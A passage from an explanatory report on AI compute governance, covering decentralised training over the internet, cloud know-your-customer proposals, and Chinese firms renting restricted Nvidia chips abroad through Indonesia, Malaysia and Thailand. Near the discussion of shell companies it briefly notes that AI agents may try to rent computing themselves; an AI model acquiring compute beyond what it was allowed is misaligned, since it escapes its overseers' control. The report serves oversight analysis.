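A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse. The penalty shrank as models grew, and with two copies it disappeared. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. But with four copies, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, and the team did not report results for eight copies at the largest size.

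*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) fills part of that gap. It reports that a newer version of DiLoCo, with eight copies of the model, performed about as well as ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters.

A large volunteer network might need thousands of copies. Using results from Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight means a developer needs 1.5 times as much training compute to get the same model. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites with one copy each might need about six times the compute of a single cluster. That figure is a long extrapolation from at most eight copies, but it suggests that adding many small sites is much less useful than adding a few large ones.

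### Memory and bandwidth

DiLoCo reduces traffic but not memory use, because every site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For 72 billion parameters that is about 1.15 terabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight B200s. Covenant's software moved data to the server's main memory whenever the chips did not need it. A model several times larger would require several linked servers at each site, which fewer people could contribute.

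Developers can instead divide the model, so that each machine holds only a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next machine. The machines then have to communicate throughout every training step. This approach suits larger models better, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data passed on but quadruples the calculation. Pluralis, a company that builds systems for decentralised training, compresses the intermediate results by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has used this approach to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, through a volunteer network.

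Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth larger models would need. For a 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits a second for the chips to spend half their time computing, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needs 0.7. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time with DiLoCo takes 13.3 gigabits a second, over 200 times the typical home upload speed. Compression like Covenant's could greatly reduce this, though nobody has shown that such heavy compression works for a model of that size.

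Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains, even though internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim, but Epoch AI, which does not sell decentralized training systems, also concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible.

### Could a network gather enough chips?

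Epoch AI is more doubtful that decentralised projects can assemble the hardware. It estimates that Covenant's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta. But based on the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues give, 20 participants performed only about 9 × 10^16 FLOP a second, so the network was probably over 3,000 times slower than the data centre.

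To estimate how large such a network could become, Epoch AI looks at two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build a gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so this comparison shows only how much money a decentralised project can attract if it pays people well enough.

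Epoch AI also points out that the world has far more AI chips than any single data centre, and that many may be idle at times. There were fewer idle chips in early 2026, when on-demand H100s sold out. An owner with eight spare B200s could rent them to an ordinary customer instead, so a training network has to offer at least as much as that customer would pay.

Training Covenant-72B this way was not obviously cheaper than training it on a normal rented cluster. If each participant used eight B200s, the whole run took about 380,000 GPU-hours, including the rejected work. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.1 million. A company with that much money could have rented a cluster of a few hundred chips and avoided the rejected work and the slow connections. The advantage of a network like Covenant's is that no one has to raise all the money or find all the chips in one place.

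Jaghouar and colleagues predicted in their INTELLECT-1 report that pooled computing could eventually exceed the capacity of any single company's data centres. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. The slower growth between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B supports that forecast. Epoch AI also expects the largest AI companies to stay out, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

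### Linked data centres under one company

Large companies may spread their training across several data centres for a different reason, which is that it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity at one location. They can connect these sites with their own cables. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes this from training on chips with many owners. A company with linked sites still has a single point of control, and it doesn't have to check its own machines for cheating.

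It also doesn't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an imaginary 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. The sites would exchange full gradients after every step:

- Each step takes about 5 seconds, and the aim is to finish the exchange within a quarter of a second, so that it adds no more than 5% to the length of the run.
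- Light takes 24 thousandths of a second to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so distance causes little delay.
- Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model in the remaining time takes 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites.
- The fibre and switches for this would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

A company with its own fibre can therefore train a large model across several sites, which volunteers on the public internet can't do. Google split its training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there. Linked sites need permits in several places and have more connections that can fail, and a future training method might need faster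 communication than the fibre allows.

### What this means for oversight

Officials applying rules for very large data centres would still find a training run spread across linked sites, like the one Epoch AI describes. The smallest of its 23 sites would use 300 megawatts, about twelve times as much as Amazon's system of 20,000 H100 chips. An official who looked at each site separately would underestimate the run's size, but could work out the total by asking the company that controls the sites.

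A search for large sites or large customers would not find a run like Covenant-72B. A server with eight B200s looks like any other rented server, and a participant may have rented it from a neocloud that knows nothing about the project. If each server had eight B200s, the servers whose work went into the model at any one time were equivalent to about 310 H100s by TPP, less than half the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

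Covenant AI published the run's parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate that the run passed the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. Outsiders know much less about who supplied the computing power. The blockchain lists at least 70 participants, but only by account number, and accounts can change hands.

Today's networks also depend on a few central services. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's own servers recorded each contributor's hardware and internet address. A regulator seeking information about such a run could start with the organiser, which usually knows more about the whole run than any company renting out the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that no training system had become fully decentralised by 2025, though some developers were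 aiming for it. If they succeed, future runs may have no organiser for a regulator to contact.

For now, these training runs are too small to weaken oversight much. If the largest run that regulators can't see is about 200 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, a rule covering runs above that threshold remains almost as effective. But if the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, regulators could miss a run that qualifies after only slight growth in these networks.

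Reinforcement learning could cause tracking problems sooner, because it can improve a model that someone else has already pretrained. In INTELLECT-2, the central cluster did less than a fifth of the computing. The rest was spread over hundreds of machines whose owners each saw only a small part, so an official who counted only the central cluster's work would have missed most of the computing.

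## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

Some contributors to INTELLECT-2 or Covenant-72B may have rented the machines they contributed, and US law did not generally require the rental companies to identify them. Banks have had such a duty for decades. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud providers. The proposal seems never to have taken effect, but its text sets out in detail what such a duty would involve.

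### Why start with the cloud provider

Researchers had called for KYC rules on AI computing before the department published its proposal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, base their case on how renting out a chip differs from selling it. A government can't recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it, and the buyer can combine many small purchases into one large system. A rented chip stays with the provider, which already records each customer's chip-hours for billing and can cut the customer off. Unlike a ban on sales, rules on rentals therefore let a government allow small rentals while stopping large ones, and tighten the rules later for chips already in use.

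For this reason they opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to push those customers towards other suppliers or Chinese chips. They wanted the government to learn who was renting what, and then restrict particular companies.

Their scheme has four main parts:

- Threshold: the duty begins at a set amount of computing. They suggest the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with regular reviews.
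- Identity checks: the provider collects a company's proof of incorporation, directors and tax number. It also collects the name, nationality, home address and identity number of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It checks these details against official registers and asks what the computing is for.
- Records: the provider keeps a record of every large rental it grants or refuses, and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
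- Reports: the provider tells the government about high-risk customers, such as companies on a sanctions list or companies whose funding is unclear.

A provider would use its billing records to see how close a customer was to the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the provider assumed 40% utilisation, the limit would be 7 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the limit, or 3.5 million and 5.6 million hours. A customer that reached the limit without passing the checks would lose access.

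This method would overestimate the size of many training runs. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final run needs, because of experiments and repeated attempts. Low utilisation, as with Trinity Large, also makes the estimate too high. The error does little harm here, since it only means some customers have to identify themselves early.

Egan and Heim expected very few customers to come near the threshold by accident, because a handful of developers used far more computing than everyone else. That gap has since narrowed. Arcee, for example, which has about 30 employees, used an eighth of 10^25 FLOP for Trinity Large.

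In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a wider set of roles for cloud providers, and the table lists all four. They compare providers with airlines, which the law requires to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some passengers.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the models and data on its machines | Preventing the theft of a model's weights |
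| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of who used how much computing | Tracing a customer after an incident |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their reports are accurate | Confirming that a developer reported a run above a threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence |

The cloud provider's role as verifier matters most for the laws in Europe, California and New York, which rely on developers to count their own training compute. Heim and colleagues think providers could estimate a computing job's type and size from data they already hold, but could not tell what text a model was trained on.

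They also want the duties to cover companies that train on their own chips. A rule that covered only cloud customers would have missed Grok 4, which xAI trained in its own data centre.

### Whom the proposal covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), contains draft rules to carry out two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added requirements for reports on large training runs and for identity checks by foreign resellers.

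The draft applied to any American company that rented out computing on which customers could run their own software. It included bare metal and free trials, and it treated American resellers as providers. It therefore covered hyperscalers and neoclouds, and probably marketplaces. It did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

The bureau proposed no exemption for small companies because it feared that unregulated access to even a small provider could let attackers harm the wider network and critical infrastructure. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher number includes every telecommunications reseller in the country because the bureau did not know how many of them resold cloud computing.

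A provider would first have to work out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. The draft defined a beneficial owner much as Egan and Heim do, as a person who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them were American, the remaining duties would not apply. From a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

- its legal name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
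- for a company, the country where it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners
- its means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet address, date and time of each connection to the account

The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could make the checks stricter for riskier customers. It would also need a policy on when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify, and would have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

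The draft set no minimum amount of computing for these checks. A foreign student renting one H100 for an hour would have to identify herself, while an American company renting 10,000 would only have to show that it was American. Egan and Heim's scheme would require a thorough check of the company and no check of the student. They had suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones above the threshold.

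A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse. It would still have to report large training runs.

### Reports on training runs

Under the draft, a provider would have 15 days to tell the Commerce Department about a deal with a foreign customer that could lead to training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any thefts in the previous four years.

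The Bureau of Industry and Security left a FLOP threshold out of the draft and planned to publish the technical conditions separately, so it could update them as AI changed. Biden's order contained a temporary figure of 10^26 operations, which applied only to training on a large cluster inside a single data centre.

The duty depended on what the provider knew. The draft counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring obvious signs. An order for 30,000 linked H100s for three months would be a strong sign of a training run. But a provider renting out bare-metal servers might not be able to tell whether the customer was training a model or serving one to millions of users.

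The bureau gave examples of less obvious cases:

- An American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. It has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits for a large training run.
- An American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign customer, and the project grows. The duty begins when the company has reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.
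- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in another firm's building. The company doing the training has to report it, and the owner of the building does not.

### Responsibility for resellers

Foreign resellers worried the bureau because a reseller might keep no record of its customers, and American investigators would have trouble getting any records it did keep. The draft therefore made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could supply a reseller only if the reseller ran its own identity programme to the same standard. If the reseller did not correct a failure, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

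Resellers would also report large training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports on to the department. American resellers would have to check their own customers, but could adopt their supplier's programme instead of designing one.

These duties could have helped officials trace who was using sublet chips. A start-up that sublet part of its cluster would probably have counted as a provider itself, so if a foreign university rented the chips through a marketplace, someone in the chain would have had to identify the university. An official could then have traced the chips from the neocloud to the start-up to the university.

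### What became of the proposal

The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024. It had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on training runs and the checks by foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have required providers to identify foreign customers, but it seems not to have issued a final rule.

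The US rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have links to China or other restricted countries, as Jones Day explains. This is narrower than a general duty to identify everyone who rents chips. The EU, California and New York place their AI duties on developers instead of cloud companies.

India went further in April 2022, when its computer security agency, CERT-In, directed data centres and cloud providers to register their customers' verified names and addresses, their ownership, and their reasons for renting. Providers must keep this information for at least five years. The directions are meant for cybersecurity investigations and don't cover how much computing a customer uses, so they could help officials identify a customer they already know about but not find the largest customers.

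### What providers check at sign-up

In 2021 the Commerce Department asked cloud companies and others what providers checked before opening an account. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the replies described no common practice, but providers normally required an email address and a means of payment. The replies predate the boom in neoclouds.

By 2024 the bureau believed that many providers already collected most of the information its draft would require. Collecting information is easier than verifying it, because a customer can type any name into a form. A card payment gives some assurance, since a bank has identified the cardholder, but the provider usually sees only the card details. A cryptocurrency payment may give no such assurance.

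There is little public evidence about how neoclouds and marketplaces check their customers. Providers probably know more about customers who sign contracts than about those who rent by the hour. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already do something close to know-your-customer (KYC) checks to make sure the customer can pay.

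Even a careful credit check may not reveal who ultimately owns a company. A newly formed company with plenty of money could satisfy a sales team without naming those owners.

### Adding up one customer's computing

If a customer rents chips from four companies, none of them knows how many it rents in total. The Commerce Department would not have known either, because the proposal would have left most of the information with the providers.

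| Information | Who would hold it | What the department would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers' names, owners and connections | The provider or reseller | The number of customers, and details of unverified foreign accounts, once a year |
| Names of foreign resellers | The provider | A list, once a year |
| Chip-hours rented by each customer | The provider, in its bills | Nothing |
| A foreign customer's large training run | The provider, if it knew | A report within 15 days |

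The department could have compared different providers' reports on large training runs. But a provider would report a run only if it knew its customer was training a large enough model, and a provider supplying a quarter of the computing might not know.

American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their money across several banks or days to avoid being reported, which Congress made a crime. Egan and Heim expect that some AI developers might also divide projects to stay below a threshold. Others would divide them for ordinary reasons, as Arcee did when it moved its smaller models to a different cluster for post-training.

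How much this matters depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. Splitting it equally among four providers would still require more than 8,000 linked chips from each, which few companies could supply. All four would notice such an order, even if none knew the total. The customer would also have to make the four clusters work together or use them one after another.

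A run of 10^24 FLOP is much easier to hide among ordinary rentals. A customer could split it equally among ten providers, renting 33 H100s from each for 90 days and paying each about $165,000. An order of that size would not suggest a larger project.

Cloud providers could share information, but American competition law may restrict this because they are rivals. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what the law allows. As a precedent, they cite a statement by US competition authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. They also mention private set intersection, a method that lets two companies find which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The companies would still have to add up the chip-hours for each shared customer.

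Sending every large customer's chip-hours to one government office would be simpler. The office would need a reliable way to match customers across providers, such as the tax numbers in Egan and Heim's scheme. The bureau left national identification numbers out of its draft because providers would find them too burdensome to verify. The office would also need to know about resale, or it would count the same hours twice when Microsoft rented out CoreWeave's chips.

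Even an accurate total for each customer would not show how much computing went into each model. A company may train several models at once, and in a project such as Covenant-72B, many customers contribute to a single model. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US rule of November 2026 adds up computing across linked data centres. This method covers one operator with several sites better than a customer with several unconnected suppliers.

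### Privacy and cost

The 2024 draft would have made providers record when and from where foreign customers connected. Some commenters feared this would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that privacy law either did not protect this information or allowed this use of it. The draft would also have required providers to limit which employees could see the records. Americans would have had to give some personal details too, because a provider can't tell that a customer is American without asking.

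Egan and Heim say their scheme can measure computing use without looking at a customer's code or data. That addresses the concern about trade secrets, but their identity checks would still collect home addresses and identity numbers. The threshold protects customers' privacy better because it limits the checks to a few very large customers.

It also limits the cost. The bureau estimated that checking one new foreign customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, about the price of renting an H100 for 17 hours at the March 2026 contract rate. That is trivial compared with a $16.5 million training run, but more than the price of renting a single chip for an afternoon.

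The bureau's figures suggest that a provider with 100 new foreign customers a year would spend about $11,000 to set up its programme and $10,500 a year to run it. A neocloud that kept 64 H100s fully rented at the March 2026 price would earn about $1.3 million a year, so running the programme would cost less than 1% of its revenue. A popular marketplace would spend more. The bureau assumed that each company would have at most 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, but 50,000 would cost about $2 million.

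Heim and colleagues expect oversight of providers to have little effect on competition, because they would limit it to the largest customers and the companies able to serve them. The 2024 proposal had no such limit, so their argument does not apply to it.

### Shell companies and providers abroad

A customer can hide its identity behind a shell company, which exists mainly on paper. Some commenters on the department's plans doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register.

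The exemption would have been a particular problem for the 2024 draft, which let a provider stop its checks once it established that a customer and its owners were American. The draft did require providers to check such claims with reasonable care. Egan and Heim also suggest that officials investigate some customers themselves, which is practical if only a few dozen companies rent at the largest scale. They add that AI agents may try to rent computing, so a provider should confirm that a real legal entity is behind each account.

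Customers could also go to a provider in another country. Several companies warned the department that they would lose foreign business if it could order them to close accounts. The draft did not cover a foreign company that rented out its own chips in its own country, even if the chips came from Nvidia.

Egan and Heim replied that American companies owned most of the world's large data centres in 2023, so a US rule alone would still have a wide effect. In the longer term, they wanted other countries to adopt the same checks and an international body to set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. They saw a threat to withhold American chips as a last resort. Heim and colleagues went further, concluding that oversight through cloud providers would succeed only if many countries took part.

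The second view looks stronger in 2026 because providers outside the United States have a lot of computing power to rent, including the Asian data centres that offered their spare chips to Americans in November.

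## Chinese companies renting restricted chips through third countries

Until November 2026, US law stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's fastest chips but generally let them rent the same chips abroad. The controls applied to physical shipments, and regulators had little authority over who used a chip remotely in another country, as Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to cloud access, but the Senate had not voted on it by early November.

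In one very small early case, Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. The university went through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. At the average price that spring, the money would have rented one eight-chip H100 server for about a month. Amazon said it complied with US trade law.

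### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays the newspaper's account of the deal:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers.
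2. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company.
3. INF Tech signed a contract for the computing power. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the talks but did not sign.
4. Indosat bought 32 racks of servers from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips, for a total of 2,304.
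5. Indosat installed the racks at its site in Jakarta in October 2025.

Indosat therefore owned and ran the chips, and INF Tech used them remotely. In the Journal's account the chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer described them as having "made their way to China".

Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, and Aivres is an American company. According to PC Gamer, Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns one-third of Aivres' parent, but that stake did not make the sale to Indosat unlawful. A Biden-era chip export rule would have prevented the deal, but the Trump administration never put the rule into effect.

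INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers had to meet the same regulations. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any chips. Nobody has publicly shown that INF Tech passed computing power to the Chinese military, though critics of such deals argue that Beijing could compel any Chinese company to help.

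Measured by TPP, INF Tech's chips were equivalent to about 5,300 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in eight weeks, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take a year and a half. The cluster is larger than most start-ups can rent, close in size to the one Arcee used for Trinity Large, and about seven times the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

### Megaspeed and its customers

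Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, operated on a much larger scale. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Trade records showed that most of these came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. By November 2026 the newspaper put Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia board opens investigation after reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted* (2026).

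Bloomberg had trouble explaining how Megaspeed paid for its imports, which were worth many thousands of times the cash it held, according to Thairath Online's account of the investigation. Later reports suggest that customers supplied much of the money. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* adds that Apex received a claim on some of those companies' assets in return.

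Reuters then reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a repost of the story, lists two entries for Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered the full price of the hardware. Both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, which fits a rental better than a sale.

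| Role | Who | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Megaspeed's subsidiaries, such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia | Who ultimately controlled Megaspeed |
| Operator | Megaspeed, in Malaysia and Indonesia | Whether it had installed all the chips |
| Contract holder | Apex and other customers | How much each customer received |
| User | Probably Chinese companies, including Alibaba | Who ran which jobs |

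Ownership was more complicated than in the Jakarta case. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations, according to corporate records obtained by The Straits Times (*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). CoreWeave's lenders have a similar claim on its servers, but Apex, which could claim Speedmatrix's equipment after a default, belonged to a Chinese group that could not have bought the newest chips for use in China.

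### What investigators suspect

Renting chips to Chinese customers was legal in itself. US investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China without a licence, and whether it was really a Chinese company, though it was registered in Singapore. Crypto News Navigator, relaying Bloomberg, reports that either finding would mean a breach of US controls. So even chips that stayed in Malaysia could be part of a violation if Megaspeed had bought them on behalf of a Chinese company.

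The evidence that chips reached China is circumstantial. A US export official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times' reporting, says officials worried that Megaspeed would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof. In December 2025 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres appeared to be running. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could a shortage of space or power, or data centres Bloomberg didn't know about. The contracts Reuters reviewed named no end users and did not show any hardware reaching China.

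Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026). A full count would help settle whether chips are missing, provided the firm checked serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records, but it would not show who had used the chips.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments published their own timeline that month. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation*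 (2026) notes that the departments announced no charges and did not explain why Nvidia had stopped selling.

Nvidia's decision may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards and asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. Even if Nvidia refuses to sell to a customer, a server maker or a sister company may still supply it.

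The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them and are unlikely to get one. Ten days earlier, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained publicly about the delay in listing them. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

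### The crisis at Nvidia

Megaspeed became widely known because of reports about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In early November 2026 the New York Times and the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen not related to him, was passing information to Beijing. They also reported that US officials believed the two had had a romantic relationship. These claims relied on unnamed officials. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that China called the spying allegation groundless and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

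On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Jensen Huang apologised to employees the same day for being unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone else. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November after further reports about his personal life, then reinstated him on 22 November. It said he had been candid with directors, and that information from government officials had convinced them his return posed no security risk, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026).

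The inquiries continued after his return. California's attorney general had subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November, seeking details of its statements to investors and of any chips or confidential information that might have ended up in China. House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. Nvidia had formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

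The personal allegations are little evidence of where Megaspeed's chips went. They matter to oversight mainly because Nvidia decides which buyers to trust before it ships anything, and the government relied on Nvidia's sales records to investigate Megaspeed. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) told the Commerce Department that it was still hard to get chipmakers to check their customers properly.

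### Moonshot AI

Three separate reports have named Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory that develops the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a version of Blackwell, and was using them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Infobae reports that Moonshot did not comment at the time. If Moonshot owned the servers, as "acquired" suggests, a different part of the law would have applied than if it had rented them. US guidance of May 2026 sought to close a potential loophole for shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026).

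Documents filed with Beijing regulators later provided firmer evidence of rental. In August 2026, Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the value per server was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. It does not give the servers' location. If they were in China, Moonshot was renting chips that someone had brought into the country despite US controls.

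Four unnamed sources told CNBC that Moonshot had also looked for Blackwell chips in Europe. One mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more chips. None knew of a completed deal. Two said Moonshot wanted the chips mainly to run its models for users, while a third said it was also interested in training. Moonshot had not replied to CNBC when the story was published.

One source described a proposal under which Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted the extra money in case a future law stopped the rental. The neoclouds might then have to find another customer at short notice while still repaying their loans for the chips.

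### How the cases came to light

| Case | Main public evidence |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen University on Amazon's cloud | Chinese procurement documents |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | A newspaper investigation with sources close to the deal |
| Megaspeed | An official investigation, trade data, company filings and internal documents |
| Moonshot in Thailand | A White House official's post |
| Moonshot's 32 rented servers | Filings with Beijing regulators |
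| Moonshot's talks in Europe | Unnamed sources |

The public did not learn of any of these rentals from a cloud company's routine report. Indosat knew its customer's name, and Amazon or its intermediary could have identified Shenzhen University, but neither company had a general duty to tell the US government. The Commerce Department says its monitoring detected Megaspeed, but that monitoring looked for diverted hardware and would not necessarily have flagged a Chinese customer using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

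Host governments have also learned of rentals from the press. In June 2025 Malaysia began checking a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of training data. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The local operator would have known about the customer at the time, but Malaysian officials apparently had to check afterwards whether the report was true.

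Procurement papers and company filings are good evidence of who signed a contract, but they exist for only some deals. A private company that rents through a subsidiary and keeps its staff quiet could easily escape notice. Journalists also have more reason to pursue large or unusual deals, so the known cases are a poor guide to how many there are. Location checks on chips could have helped establish whether Megaspeed's hardware was still in Malaysia, but they would not have identified INF Tech as a user, because the chips it used were where Indosat said they were.

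### How much computing is involved

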